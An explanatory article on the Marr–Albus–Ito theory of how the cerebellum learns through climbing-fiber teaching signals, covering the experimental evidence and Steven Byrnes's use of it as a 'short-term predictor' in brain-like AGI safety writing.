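# The Marr–Albus–Ito theory of the cerebellum and its use in brain-like AGI safety

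## What did Marr, Albus and Ito propose about the cerebellum?

The cerebellum is a structure at the back of the brain, beneath the cerebral hemispheres. People with damage there can still move, but less accurately and with less coordination. Around 1970, David Marr, Masao Ito and James Albus each published a theory of how the cerebellum learns, and neuroscientists now usually treat the three as one, the Marr–Albus–Ito theory. It holds that the cerebellum does supervised learning. Each output cell learns to respond to particular situations, and a separate input, the climbing fiber, carries the signal that makes the cell's response change.

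The theory appears in writing on AI safety because of Steven Byrnes, who researches how people could safely use an artificial general intelligence that learned and thought on the same principles as the brain. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* (last revised January 2026), Byrnes includes the cerebellum in the more than 90% of the brain that "learns from scratch", meaning that its outputs are useless at first and become useful only through learning within a lifetime. The cerebellum is also his first example of a "short-term predictor", a circuit that learns to predict a signal a fraction of a second before it arrives.

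In supervised learning, the teaching signal provides the output the learner should have produced, as when a teacher writes the correct spelling beside a pupil's misspelled word. In reinforcement learning, the signal indicates only how good the outcome was, so a cook who sees only how much soup the guests leave has to find a better recipe by trial and error. In self-supervised learning, the correct answer comes from the learner's own stream of input, as when someone listening to a friend guesses the next word and then hears it.

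### The circuit

The cerebellar cortex, the folded outer sheet of the cerebellum, has nearly the same wiring everywhere, which is a large part of its appeal to theorists. Mossy fibers bring in information about muscles, joints, skin, balance and activity in the cerebral cortex. They excite granule cells, tiny neurons that each combine input from about four mossy fibers. *50 Years Since the Marr, Ito, and Albus Models of the Cerebellum* (Kawato, Ohmae and colleagues, 2020) estimates that humans have about 50 billion granule cells, more than all the other neurons in the brain together, and some 250 million mossy fibers.

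The axon of a granule cell rises towards the surface and splits into a T. The crossbar, called the parallel fiber, runs a millimeter or more in each direction. It passes at right angles through the flat, fan-shaped branches of several hundred Purkinje cells and excites most of them. Purkinje cells are large inhibitory neurons and the only output of the cerebellar cortex. They suppress neurons in the cerebellar nuclei, deeper in the cerebellum, which send signals to the rest of the brain. When a Purkinje cell stops firing, the nuclear neurons it suppresses fire more.

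In *A Theory of Cerebellar Cortex*, Marr (1969) wrote that a single Purkinje cell in the cat has about 200,000 parallel fiber synapses, through which about 7,000 mossy fibers can influence it. He took the first figure from anatomists and calculated the second. Granule cells have about 4.5 dendrites each, so 200,000 of them make about 900,000 contacts with mossy fibers. Each mossy fiber reaches a given Purkinje cell by about 150 routes, so these contacts come from about 6,000 different fibers. Marr rounded this up to 7,000 to allow for fibers at the edges.

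Each Purkinje cell also receives a single climbing fiber from the inferior olive, a brainstem nucleus. The fiber winds around the cell's branches and makes contact almost everywhere along them. One impulse from the fiber sets off a burst of activity in the cell, but the fiber fires only once or twice a second, which is slow for carrying the details of a movement. Marr, Albus and Ito all concluded that the fiber's function is to change the cell's other 200,000 synapses.

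### Learning a movement from its context

Marr's theory is about how deliberate skills become automatic. He assumed that the brain can build any action from "elemental movements", such as a small movement of one finger, and that each olive cell responds to the command for one of them. Each olive cell has its own Purkinje cell, which in Marr's scheme can trigger the same movement.

In Marr's theory, when someone practices a scale on the piano, the cerebrum sends a command for each finger movement, and a copy of the command makes the matching olive cell fire. That cell's climbing fiber excites a Purkinje cell while some of the parallel fibers are also active, in a pattern that reflects the context, such as where the hand is and which key was pressed last. Marr proposed that every parallel fiber synapse active within roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds of the climbing fiber grows stronger, up to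 a fixed maximum. He wrote of this rule, "If this is not true, the theory collapses." After enough practice, the context alone excites the Purkinje cell, and the finger moves without a command for that movement. The movement produces a new context, which excites another Purkinje cell, and so on through the scale.

Marr's theory is weak on how the cerebellum's output produces movement. Purkinje cells inhibit their targets, so something downstream has to turn their signal into a command to move, and Marr simply assumed that the nervous system can do this.

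The scheme also limits what can drive the olive. In a fast movement the context changes from moment to moment, so a climbing fiber that fired late would attach the movement to the wrong context. Marr concluded that for such skills the olive must receive the movement command, not sensory feedback about the result. For posture and balance, where contexts change slowly, he added a different arrangement after two colleagues criticized his original version. Sensory receptors drive the olive cell, and the Purkinje cell's action reduces whatever excited those receptors. For example, a child learning to stand acquires a reflex that corrects a tilt, but only in the context of standing, and the child can suspend it by no longer wanting to stand. The climbing fiber here signals that something is wrong, which is close to Ito's view.

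### Telling contexts apart

Marr proposed that granule cells recode similar inputs so that they overlap less (pattern separation). A Purkinje cell can then learn one context without also responding to every similar one. Each granule cell receives input from only a few mossy fibers and fires only when enough of them are active together, so it responds to a particular small combination of fibers, which Marr called a "codon", rather than to any single fiber.

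Suppose a context activates L mossy fibers and a granule cell needs R of them. The context then contains L!/(R!(L − R)!) combinations of R fibers. If a second context also activates L fibers and shares W of them with the first, the two share W!/(R!(W − R)!) combinations. The fraction of combinations they share is close to (W/L)^R when L and W are much larger than R. Since W/L is less than one, the contexts share a smaller fraction of their combinations than of their fibers.

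| Active mossy fibers in common | Pairs in common | Threes in common | Fours in common | Fives in common |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 25% | 12% | 6% | 3% |
| 70% | 49% | 34% | 24% | 17% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% | 59% |

So recoding helps a lot with moderately similar contexts but only modestly with near-duplicates. Contexts that share half of their active fibers share about 6% of their four-fiber combinations, but contexts that share 90% still share about 66%. The combinations cannot get much larger, because no granule cell has more than seven dendrites. Marr accepted that this limits how finely the cerebellum can discriminate, and thought control must return to the cerebrum beyond that limit.

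The number of granule cells that respond also matters, and Marr proposed that Golgi cells limit it. These inhibitory neurons make granule cells harder to fire when mossy fibers are more active. In Marr's model, which assumes random wiring, 500 active mossy fibers would fire about 8,100 of the 200,000 granule cells that feed one Purkinje cell if each granule cell needed at least two active inputs to fire, but only about 500 if each needed at least three.

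Keeping that number small lets the cell learn more contexts. Marr treated each synapse as either unchanged or fully strengthened, and supposed that each learned context strengthens n of the cell's 200,000 synapses at random. The share of synapses left unchanged is 1 − n/200,000 after one context and (1 − n/200,000)^x after x contexts. He allowed at most 70% of the synapses to change, so the cell's capacity is the largest x for which the unchanged share stays above 0.3. This gives 480 contexts for n = 500 and 47 for n = 5,000.

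The 70% ceiling exists because the cell must ignore contexts it has not learned. A learned context with 500 active parallel fibers activates 500 strengthened synapses, while an unfamiliar one activates about 350 by chance. Marr calculated that a threshold between these numbers would separate the two correctly more than 99% of the time. He still estimated capacity cautiously, at probably more than 200 contexts per cell. He also thought the assumption of randomness was probably false, and warned that a cell with many overlapping learned contexts might respond to ones it had never learned.

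### The Purkinje cell as a perceptron

James Albus, who worked at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, approached the same circuit from machine learning. In *A Theory of Cerebellar Function* (1971), he compared the Purkinje cell to the output cell of a perceptron, an early artificial neural network. The output cell multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Training lowers the weights of all active inputs if the cell fires when it should not, raises them if it stays silent when it should fire, and leaves the weights unchanged if the cell is right.

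A bare perceptron fails on some very simple tasks. In Albus's example, a cell with two inputs should fire for 01 and 10 but not for 00 or 11. To stay silent for 00, it needs a threshold of zero or higher. To fire for 01 and 10, it needs each weight to exceed that threshold. But then the sum of the weights also exceeds the threshold, so the cell fires for 11, and no choice of weights works. A recoding layer of five cells between the inputs and the output cell solves the problem by turning 01 into 00100, 10 into 01001, 00 into 10000 and 11 into 00010. No two patterns now share an active cell, so the perceptron can get every answer right with at most one adjustment per pattern.

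A separate cell for every possible input would solve any task of this sort, but N inputs would need 2^N cells, and the network could not generalize. Albus argued that granule cells are a compromise. N inputs feed at least 100N granule cells, and Golgi cells keep only about 1% of those active. Twenty on-off inputs can form about a million patterns, while 2,000 cells with 20 active at a time can form more than 10^47. Each weight also affects only 1% of the decisions, so a correction for one context rarely disrupts another, and learning is fast. Albus simulated a network of this size and found that two very similar mossy fiber patterns produced granule cell patterns that agreed in some cells and differed entirely in others. He conceded that it was unclear how much this would improve recognition in a real cerebellum.

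Albus and Marr mostly agree up to this point, but they disagree about the direction of learning. Albus compared the climbing fiber to the food that makes a dog salivate in classical conditioning. A climbing fiber burst makes the Purkinje cell pause for 15 to 30 milliseconds. If parallel fibers make the cell fire towards the end of that pause, the firing counts as an error, and every active synapse weakens in proportion to how much it contributed. Eventually the mossy fiber pattern produces the pause on its own, as a bell comes to produce salivation. Purkinje cells are inhibitory, so the pause releases the nuclear neurons below them. This gave Albus a route from Purkinje cell to movement, which Marr had only assumed.

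Albus's most interesting argument for weakening is that it keeps learning stable. Suppose that synapses instead strengthened whenever a parallel fiber and a Purkinje cell fired together. A stronger synapse would make the Purkinje cell fire more, which would strengthen the synapse faster, until it reached its maximum strength. Albus imagined two Purkinje cells on the same parallel fiber, one with a climbing fiber twice as active as the other's. At first their synapses would differ in strength by two to one, but with enough practice both would reach the maximum, erasing the difference that stored the memory. Weakening slows itself down, because a weaker synapse contributes less to wrong firing and so receives a smaller correction. This fits the ordinary experience that long practice refines a skill rather than erasing it.

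The argument applies only partly to Marr's model. His synapses have a maximum strength from the start, and rehearsing one context only affects synapses already at that maximum. The problem is all the other activity in a day. Albus estimated that climbing fibers in a conscious animal fire about two bursts a second. If each burst strengthened 500 random synapses, a Purkinje cell would use up Marr's 480 contexts in four minutes. Marr had suggested some solutions, including gradual decay and a rule that responds only to intense climbing fiber activity. Albus doubted that any decay could prevent saturation over minutes and still preserve skills for years, and he seems to have had the stronger argument.

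Albus saw that if excitatory synapses could only weaken, the Purkinje cell would end up silent whatever its input. He therefore proposed that the same rule weakens parallel fiber synapses on basket and stellate cells, the small neurons that inhibit Purkinje cells, so that excitation and inhibition fall together. He also suggested that new synapses might keep growing. He estimated that a Purkinje cell with both kinds of input adjustable could sort some 200,000 patterns, a thousand times Marr's figure. The two numbers are not quite comparable, because Albus counted patterns that a cell could sort into two classes, while Marr counted contexts that it could pick out from a background of unfamiliar ones.

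### Steadying the eyes

Ito applied the theory to the vestibulo-ocular reflex, which laboratories could measure. When the head turns, this reflex turns the eyes the opposite way, keeping the image of the world still on the retina. The balance organs of the inner ear drive the reflex. Eye movements don't affect those organs, so the reflex gets no feedback about its own accuracy, and something else has to calibrate it. *World Statistics Drive Learning of Cerebellar Internal Models in Adaptive Feedback Control* credits Ito with first recognizing the cerebellum's importance for this calibration, and with proposing a specific region for it, the flocculus.

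When the reflex is badly calibrated, the image slides across the retina. This retinal slip is Ito's error signal. In *Error detection and representation in the olivo-cerebellar system*, Ito (2013) traces the signal from the eye through a visual pathway in the brainstem to one part of the inferior olive, and from there along climbing fibers to the flocculus. Mossy fibers carry the head-movement signal to the flocculus, whose Purkinje cells inhibit the reflex's relay neurons in the vestibular nuclei of the brainstem.

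When slip makes a climbing fiber fire, the parallel fiber synapses active at the time or just before undergo long-term depression, a lasting weakening. The next time the head moves that way, the Purkinje cell inhibits the relay neurons less, the eyes move a little differently, and the slip should shrink. Magnifying lenses are a good test case because they make the image move further for each turn of the head. The eyes then have to turn faster than before, and slip should keep changing the synapses until they do.

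Kawato and colleagues put Ito's proposal into a formula. Let y be the Purkinje cell's output, which is the sum of its parallel fiber inputs x_i, each multiplied by its synaptic weight w_i. The cell inhibits its targets, so its effect on them is −y. If t is the effect that would have been right, the error is t − (−y), or t + y. To reduce the squared error as steeply as possible, each weight should change by

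Δw_i = −2ε(t + y)x_i

where ε is a small positive learning rate. Now suppose that the climbing fiber's firing, measured from its resting rate, represents t + y. Then active synapses weaken when the climbing fiber fires more than usual and strengthen when it fires less, and the cell needs no other information. Experimenters found the strengthening half of this rule only after they had found the depression.

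This is supervised learning in a looser sense than the spelling lesson. Retinal slip is a visual quantity and does not specify the command that the eye muscles should have received. *Cerebellar Motor Learning* describes this as a fundamental difficulty for controllers of this type. The circuit can still learn from slip, provided each climbing fiber goes to Purkinje cells whose output affects the slip it signals in the right direction. The wiring therefore supplies much of the information needed for learning, and it has to be in place before learning starts.

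### Command, teacher or error

All three theories propose that learning occurs at the synapse between parallel fiber and Purkinje cell, and that the climbing fiber controls when that synapse changes. A comparison by Kawato and colleagues shows that the theories differ in most other respects.

| | Marr | Albus | Ito |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the climbing fiber carries | The command for a movement | A command that acts as teacher, like the food in conditioning | An error |
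| What happens to active synapses | They strengthen | They weaken | They weaken |
| What the Purkinje cell does | Recognizes contexts | Recognizes contexts | Adjusts a movement by degrees |
| Role of the cerebellum | Runs the learned movement | Runs the learned movement | Tunes a pathway that lies elsewhere |
| Recoding by granule cells | Central | Central | Not discussed |

The disputes about the signal and the synapse are connected. If synapses weaken, a Purkinje cell produces an inverted copy of whatever its climbing fiber carries, and Kawato and colleagues conclude that the climbing fiber cannot then carry a teaching signal that the cell learns to reproduce. Albus's version seems to survive this objection, because the inhibition of the nuclear neurons inverts the copy again. Evidence of weakening would therefore count against Marr but would not by itself decide between Albus and Ito.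 Deciding between them requires a case where error or command occurs without the other, which an experimenter can create by moving the visual scene while the animal sits still. Ito's theory predicts that climbing fibers will respond to the resulting slip of the image across the retina. If they carry only commands, they should not respond.

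## What have experiments shown about climbing fibers and learning?

Climbing fibers respond when only the scene moves. *Acquisition phase-specific contribution of climbing fiber transmission to cerebellum-dependent motor memory* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier recordings in which a rotating visual scene made Purkinje cells in the flocculus fire complex spikes. A complex spike is the burst that a climbing fiber impulse sets off. It looks different from the simple spikes that parallel fibers drive, so researchers can count climbing fiber impulses by recording from the Purkinje cell. The result favors Ito's view that climbing fibers carry an error signal over the view that they carry only a command, but the test doesn't fully separate the two because the eyes start to follow the moving scene. The recordings also don't show whether the signal causes the cell to learn, which experimenters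 have to test by switching the signal on and off.

### Switching the signal on and off

Much of the evidence comes from eyeblink conditioning. An animal sees a light or hears a tone, and a fraction of a second later a puff of air hits its eye and makes it blink. After many pairings, it closes the eye before the puff arrives. According to the theory, mossy fibers carry the light or tone as context, and climbing fibers signal the puff. The animal should therefore still learn to blink if an experimenter stimulates its climbing fibers instead of delivering the puff.

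In 1986, Mauk and colleagues trained rabbits using electrical stimulation of the inferior olive in place of an air puff to the eye, and the rabbits learned. However, electrical stimulation can't pick out one type of cell. Silva, Ramírez-Buriticá and colleagues (2024), in *Climbing fibers provide essential instructive signals for associative learning*, used a virus to put a light-sensitive protein into the olive neurons of mice, so that a laser made the climbing fibers fire. The laser by itself caused almost no blink. Even so, after several days of pairing a white light with the laser, the mice began to blink at the white light. Seven mice received a standard dose of the virus and four received a fifth of that dose, and both groups learned about as well as mice trained with real air puffs. The blinks peaked around the time the laser was due, and they came later when the team lengthened the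 interval between the white light and the laser from 300 to 500 milliseconds.

In the reverse experiment, the team used a different protein that let the laser silence the climbing fibers during an ordinary puff. Four mice trained this way failed to learn, though they still blinked at the puff. Four mice with the same protein but no laser learned normally.

Their most persuasive result came by accident. Six mice with the standard dose of the first protein could not learn from a real puff, even with the laser off. In recordings from such mice, a puff evoked far fewer complex spikes than in normal mice, but simple spikes looked normal. At a fifth of the dose, complex spikes and learning returned. Silencing many climbing fibers at once might disturb the circuit in several ways, but this accidental change was much more selective.

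A serious rival explanation was that simple spikes drive learning, since they change along with the reflex correction that an error usually provokes. Direct stimulation of Purkinje cells does produce learned blinks. But Silva and colleagues found that the timing of these blinks depended on when the stimulation began, regardless of whether simple spikes rose or fell at that moment or when the reflex blink occurred. They then stimulated granule cells, which altered simple spikes and made the mice blink without producing complex spikes, but six mice learned nothing. Direct stimulation of Purkinje cells probably produces learning because it triggers the same calcium signals inside them as a climbing fiber does.

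Experiments on eye movements had similar results. Seo and colleagues put mice inside a rotating striped drum, where the eyes normally follow the stripes more closely with practice. Eight control mice almost doubled their gain, the ratio of eye movement to drum movement, in 50 minutes of training. Nine mice with silenced climbing fibers barely improved. Silencing the fibers during recall, or for up to six hours after training, did not damage the memory. The theory predicts this for a signal whose only function is to change synapses. One weakness is that the team could not record from the flocculus in living mice, so they checked the silencing in another part of the cerebellum, where it worked in six of eight cells.

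Climbing fiber activity doesn't always cause learning, though. Training can make the vestibulo-ocular reflex stronger or weaker, and Kimpo, Rinaldi and colleagues (2014), in *Gating of neural error signals during motor learning*, found equally robust error signals in the same climbing fibers in both cases. But climbing fiber activity on one trial predicted a change in cerebellar output on the next only when the reflex was getting stronger. Laser stimulation of climbing fibers in mice could strengthen the reflex but not weaken it. So some other part of the circuit seems able to block the signal's effect, and something other than climbing fibers must guide some learning.

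### Is long-term depression the mechanism?

In 1982, Ito and Kano discovered the weakening that Albus and Ito had predicted, according to *The cerebellum*, a review of the structure's role in navigation. It is harder to establish whether animals use this weakening when they learn.

*Prediction signals in the cerebellum*, a review of work on climbing fibers and granule cells, describes experiments on eye-movement learning in which a complex spike on one trial led to fewer simple spikes on the next. Longer complex spikes led to larger drops and larger changes in the eye movement. This suggests that a climbing fiber can convey how much to learn, despite firing only about once a second. But a cell can fire less for reasons other than weaker synapses. *Occurrence of long-term depression in the cerebellar flocculus during adaptation* examined the synapses themselves in normal animals that had just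 adapted to a moving scene. Responses at parallel fiber synapses had shrunk, and further depression was harder to induce, as expected if learning had already partly depressed those synapses.

The strongest evidence against the idea came from mutant mice. During long-term depression, a Purkinje cell removes receptors for the parallel fibers' transmitter from its surface. Earlier experiments had interfered with chemical steps well before this one, which might have affected many other processes. *Reevaluating the Role of LTD in Cerebellar Motor Learning* (Schonewille, Gao and colleagues, 2011) instead tested three lines of mice whose mutations blocked the removal of the receptors. The mice showed no impairment in adapting their vestibulo-ocular reflex, acquiring conditioned blinks or learning to walk on a ladder with moving obstacles. The paper concluded that long-term depression is not essential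 for motor learning.

*Physiology of Cerebellar Reserve* sets out two good replies in defense of the theory. First, the mice may not have lacked long-term depression at all, because other patterns of stimulation induced it in the same mutants. Second, an animal born with a mutation can compensate for it throughout development. A newer tool avoids this second problem by using light to reversibly block the removal of receptors. Switching it on in living animals impaired adaptation of the vestibulo-ocular reflex.

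An experiment on mice that undergo long-term depression more easily than normal also supports the theory. These mice lack Delphilin, a protein found at these synapses. In *Enhancement of Both Long-Term Depression Induction and Optokinetic Response Adaptation in Mice*, they increased the gain of their eye movements more than normal mice did, but their timing and general coordination were no better.

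Compensation seems plausible because learning can also occur at other sites, such as the synapses between parallel fibers and the small inhibitory neurons, where Albus had already proposed a matching change. In the simulated cerebellum of *Mesoscale simulations predict the role of synergistic cerebellar plasticity*, switching off plasticity either there or at the Purkinje cell synapse did little harm to eyeblink learning, but switching off both did serious harm. An animal whose cerebellum worked this way could lose long-term depression and still pass Schonewille and colleagues' tests. Learning may also occur further downstream, in the cerebellar nuclei. In *Synaptic mechanisms for associative learning in the cerebellar nuclei*, mice learned well-timed blinks when the cue was laser stimulation of mossy fiber endings there.

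Even the direction of a synaptic change is hard to infer from a cell's firing. A Purkinje cell's output alters movement, which in turn changes the cell's input. A model by Payne and colleagues shows that this feedback can make firing change in the opposite direction from synaptic strength. Reports that Purkinje cells fire more after learning are therefore weaker evidence against long-term depression than they seem.

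Long-term depression probably contributes to normal learning, at least for eye movements, which counts against Marr's theory, in which synapses could only strengthen. But long-term depression no longer looks like the only mechanism.

### What the signal means

Ito thought that climbing fibers signal errors in movement, and recent recordings still show such signals. In *Control of tongue movements by the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum* (2025), marmosets licked food out of tubes, and about 15% of the licks missed because the tongue hit the far edge. Climbing fibers fired much more after a miss and less than usual when the tongue entered the tube. *Cerebellar control of targeted tongue movements* (2025) reports that complex spikes occurred when a lick port moved unexpectedly, and that the tongue's path then changed on the next licks.

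Other recordings do not fit so easily. Ohmae and Medina (2015), in *Climbing fibers encode a temporal-difference prediction error during cerebellar learning in mice*, trained seven mice to blink at a cue that came 220 milliseconds before a puff, and recorded from 34 Purkinje cells in the part of the cerebellum that controls the eyelid. They compared the results with the temporal-difference error, a signal from the theory of reinforcement learning that measures how much a prediction has just changed:

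δ = r + γV′ − V

Here r is what has just arrived, V is the learner's previous prediction of what would come, V′ is its new prediction, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. For simplicity, we treat γ as 1 and count the puff as 1. After training, the cue raises the prediction from 0 to 1, so δ = 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. When the expected puff arrives, δ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the puff doesn't come, δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. An ordinary error about the puff has the same values in the last two cases, but it is zero at the cue because no puff is due yet.

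| Event | Error about the puff alone | Temporal-difference error | Climbing fibers in the experiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unexpected puff | Rise | Rise | Rise |
| Expected puff, mouse has blinked | Little change | Little change | Weaker response |
| Missing puff, mouse has blinked | Fall | Fall | Fall |
| Cue before training | No change | No change | Mostly no change, but a rise if the cue is new |
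| Cue after training | No change | Rise | Rise |

Most of the results in the table are compatible with supervised learning. The circuit can even subtract the prediction, which gives Ito's rule the signed error it requires. After training, Purkinje cells fire more slowly before the puff, which releases neurons in the cerebellar nuclei from inhibition, and some of these neurons inhibit the olive. If the puff comes, this inhibition partly cancels the excitation from the eye. If it doesn't come, the olive's firing falls below its resting rate.

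*Prediction signals in the cerebellum* draws the stronger conclusion that one result contradicts supervised learning. An unexpected puff evoked more complex spikes than a puff that followed the cue without a learned blink, though the eye was equally unprotected in both cases. This does contradict the idea that the signal indicates only whether the puff hit an open eye. But the cue could set off some inhibition of the olive even when its effect was too weak to close the eyelid, so the result does not seem decisive against supervised learning in general.

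The response to the cue is a bigger problem. It came at a fixed delay after the cue, whatever the timing of the blink, and it also occurred on trials without a learned blink, so eyelid movement can't explain it. A climbing fiber that signals only errors about the puff should not respond to a light or a tone, which rules out the narrow motor-error account for these fibers. Supervised learning more broadly is still possible because its target doesn't have to be fixed in advance. A Purkinje cell could still learn to anticipate the activity of a climbing fiber whose own response changes with training. When the review appeared, no one had shown that the response to one cue could teach an animal about an earlier cue, which is the main purpose of such a signal in temporal-difference learning.

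Heffley and colleagues, in *Coordinated cerebellar climbing fiber activity signals learned sensorimotor predictions* (2018), imaged climbing fiber activity in mice that learned to release a lever at a visual signal to earn a reward. The fibers responded most to correctly executed releases. A signal that marks correct movements cannot be a motor error signal, so this is direct evidence against the narrower account that climbing fibers signal only motor errors, at least for the region and task studied.

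In the same study, the fibers fired more when an expected reward failed to arrive, which raises a difficulty for supervised learning. *Prediction signals in the cerebellum* notes that a second laboratory found the same, whereas Ohmae and Medina had found that firing fell when an expected puff was missing. Under Ito's rule, a signal that rises after both good and bad surprises would weaken the active synapses in both cases. Diedrichsen and McDougle (2026), in *How does the cerebellum contribute to cognitive functions?*, conclude that such signals fit poorly with a signed error for supervised learning. A Purkinje cell could perhaps still learn to predict when a surprise will come, but it would need other information to correct its output.

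The role of climbing fibers in learning may differ between parts of the cerebellum. *Predictive reward-prediction errors of climbing fiber inputs integrate modular reinforcement learning* (2025), a study of mice, notes that the link between climbing fibers and reward varies across zones of the cerebellar cortex, and proposes that the fibers support both reinforcement learning and supervised learning together. In *Purkinje Cells in Crus I and II Encode the Visual Stimulus* (2026), monkeys learned which response went with which picture. Early in training, complex spikes occurred in reaction to the picture, but they later became a predictive signal before the movement. This change is hard to explain if complex spikes signal only errors, although their timing alone does not show what the cerebellum learns from them.

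### How many climbing fibers, and what kind of code?

The rule of one climbing fiber per Purkinje cell has more exceptions than anatomists once thought. In *Climbing fiber multi-innervation of mouse Purkinje dendrites with arborization common to human*, Busch and Hansel (2023) found that about a quarter of mouse Purkinje cells with several main branches receive more than one climbing fiber. In living mice, separate branches of the same cell could respond differently to sensory stimulation.

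Nearly all human Purkinje cells have several main branches. In *Non-allometric expansion and enhanced compartmentalization of Purkinje cell dendrites*, Busch and Hansel examined 44 human Purkinje cells in postmortem tissue. Five clearly had more than one climbing fiber and another 17 may have, so the share is between 11% and 50%. Much of the uncertainty comes from incomplete staining. Postmortem tissue also can't show whether the fibers carried different signals. If they do, one Purkinje cell may contain several units that learn separately, each with its own climbing fiber and group of parallel fibers. The learning rule could stay the same but apply to a branch rather than a whole cell.

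Marr and Albus also expected only a small share of granule cells to be active at a time. *Prediction signals in the cerebellum* describes several experiments, including some on awake animals, that found dense and overlapping activity. Most involved complex behavior, in which an animal has many contexts to represent at once, so the activity for any single context might still be sparse. Granule cells can also separate patterns with dense activity, as long as they expand the input and make its patterns less alike.

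The newest recordings give more support to the original idea. Diedrichsen and McDougle report that one early test was negative, but that recent experiments have found a granule cell code that is sparse and high-dimensional and combines different senses non-linearly. Granule cells are hard to record from because they are tiny and tightly packed, and the evidence is still limited.

Marr doubted his own assumption that the connections were random, and he seems to have been right. Nguyen and colleagues mapped connections in the mouse cerebellar cortex with electron microscopy in 2023 and found more shared and selective wiring than random connections would produce. In their simulations, this redundancy protected the code against noise and reduced its capacity only slightly. Marr's arithmetic is therefore best treated as an idealized estimate, but his argument for recoding the input still holds.

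### Bridging the delay

A teaching signal arrives after the activity it should correct, so a synapse needs some trace of its recent activity. Marr allowed a window of 50 to 100 milliseconds. Suvrathan and colleagues reported in 2016 that the best interval for plasticity differs between regions. In the flocculus of mice, plasticity was strongest when the climbing fiber fired about 120 milliseconds after the parallel fibers, which matches the time a visual error signal takes to reach the flocculus. In the vermis, the strip along the midline, individual cells preferred different intervals. The plasticity rule can therefore compensate for a known delay, which would not be possible with a single window for the whole cerebellum.

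Eyeblink conditioning also works with longer intervals, such as the 500 milliseconds in the experiment by Silva and colleagues, and the blink still comes at about the right time. One explanation is that different granule cells respond at different times after the cue, so a Purkinje cell only has to change the synapses that were active shortly before the puff. *Synaptic basis of a sub-second representation of time* (Barri, Wiechert and colleagues, 2022) showed in a circuit model that differences in how mossy fiber synapses strengthen and weaken within a fraction of a second could produce these different response times. The model then learned well-timed pauses in Purkinje cell firing. This explanation needs no change to the basic theory, because the memory is still stored in the strengths of the synapses.

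In 2014, Johansson and colleagues found evidence for a different explanation. *Encoding Temporal Features of Skilled Movements* describes how they stimulated parallel fibers directly as the cue and climbing fibers directly in place of the puff. This bypassed the granule cell layer, which produces the sequence that the first explanation needs. The Purkinje cell still learned to pause at a time suited to the interval, even after the experimenters blocked the inhibitory neurons around it. In a later experiment, blocking the mGluR7 receptor disrupted the timing. *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram* argues from such results that the cell stores the interval internally, which would make synaptic weights only part of what the cerebellum learns.

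The experiment is good evidence that a Purkinje cell can time an interval by itself. It doesn't show that the cell has to do so in ordinary learning, when granule cells may also supply a changing pattern of input. Nobody has identified the chemical process that would keep the time, and *Cerebellar Time and Relative Time* (2026) still lists several candidates.

Diedrichsen and McDougle say the theory has held up "remarkably well" in broad strokes. That seems fair for the role of climbing fibers in conditioned blinks and simple eye movements, where there is strong causal evidence. The theory's claims about long-term depression, the single climbing fiber and random wiring hold in a weaker form. Researchers still disagree about what the climbing fiber signal means and where timing comes from. The signal is hardest to study in the large regions of the human cerebellum that serve language and other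 kinds of thought, because animals cannot substitute for people in this research and activity in the inferior olive is still hard to detect with brain scanners.

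## How does Byrnes use the theory in his "short-term predictor"?

Byrnes starts with an example that resembles eyeblink conditioning. Someone at a golf course hears a shout of "Fore!", and half a second later a ball hits them in the face. If this happens often enough, they start to flinch at the shout without deciding to. Byrnes calls the circuit that learns this a short-term predictor.

The genome can connect a blow to the face directly to a flinch, so the brain doesn't have to learn that response. But a flinch triggered by the blow itself comes too late to help, so the brain has to learn what tends to come before a blow. Byrnes made this point in *Supervised learning of outputs in the brain*, an October 2020 blog post that contains an early version of his ideas about the cerebellum.

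A short-term predictor has three channels:

| Channel | Flinching example | Cerebellum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context: what the circuit sees | Sights and sounds, including the shout | Parallel fibers |
| Supervisor: the signal it learns to anticipate | The blow to the face | Climbing fibers |
| Output: what it emits | A command to flinch | Purkinje cells, acting through the cerebellar nuclei |

Much of the context can be irrelevant, since the algorithm finds the useful lines and ignores the rest. In the 2020 post, Byrnes warned that this mapping is too simple. The context goes through other processing before it reaches the Purkinje cells, which are an intermediate layer rather than the final output.

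### A worked example

In Byrnes's simplest version, the circuit tracks which context lines fire unusually often about 0.3 seconds before the supervisor does, and connects those lines to the output. The illustration below is not from Byrnes and uses a rule closer to Ito's, which corrects the error in each prediction.

Suppose that cue A is the shout and cue B is the sound of a club hitting a ball. Both cues start with a weight of 0. The prediction is the sum of the weights of the cues that were active 0.3 seconds earlier, and the supervisor is 1 if there is a blow and 0 if there isn't. After each trial, the weight of every active cue changes:

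new weight = old weight + 0.5 × (supervisor − prediction)

| Trial | Active cues | Prediction | Supervisor | Weight of A afterwards | Weight of B afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A and B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | B | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.125 |

After the first trial, the circuit's weights don't yet show which cue matters. Three trials later, the shout has six times the weight of the club. If the person flinches whenever the prediction exceeds 0.6, they now flinch at the shout alone but not at the club alone.

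Once A predicts every blow perfectly, this rule gives no weight to a new cue that always accompanies A, because there is no error left to correct. A simple count would connect the new cue as well.

In the real circuit the signs are different, because Purkinje cells inhibit their targets and learning weakens the synapses of the useful parallel fibers.

### Why evolution might use a supervised learner

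A hardwired circuit could also trigger a flinch, for example whenever a shape in the visual field grows quickly. It would work from birth, whereas a learned flinch develops only after a few blows. Byrnes thinks the brain can have both, and he sees two advantages in adding the learner. The learner can pick up cues that a person's ancestors never met, such as the low ceiling of a particular cave. It can also use concepts the person has learned. The neurons that represent "I am playing golf" get that meaning from experience, so the genome can't specify a connection to them.

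A reader of the series suggested a compromise, in which the predictor starts with useful weights and then improves them. Byrnes doubted that the human brain does this, but thought that nothing important in the series would change if it did.

Byrnes also argues that supervised learning would be much faster here than reinforcement learning. If a circuit has a thousand adjustable weights, one supervised error shows which way to change each of them. A reinforcement learner gets only a score, which doesn't show which weights caused a bad result, so it has to vary its behavior and see what helps.

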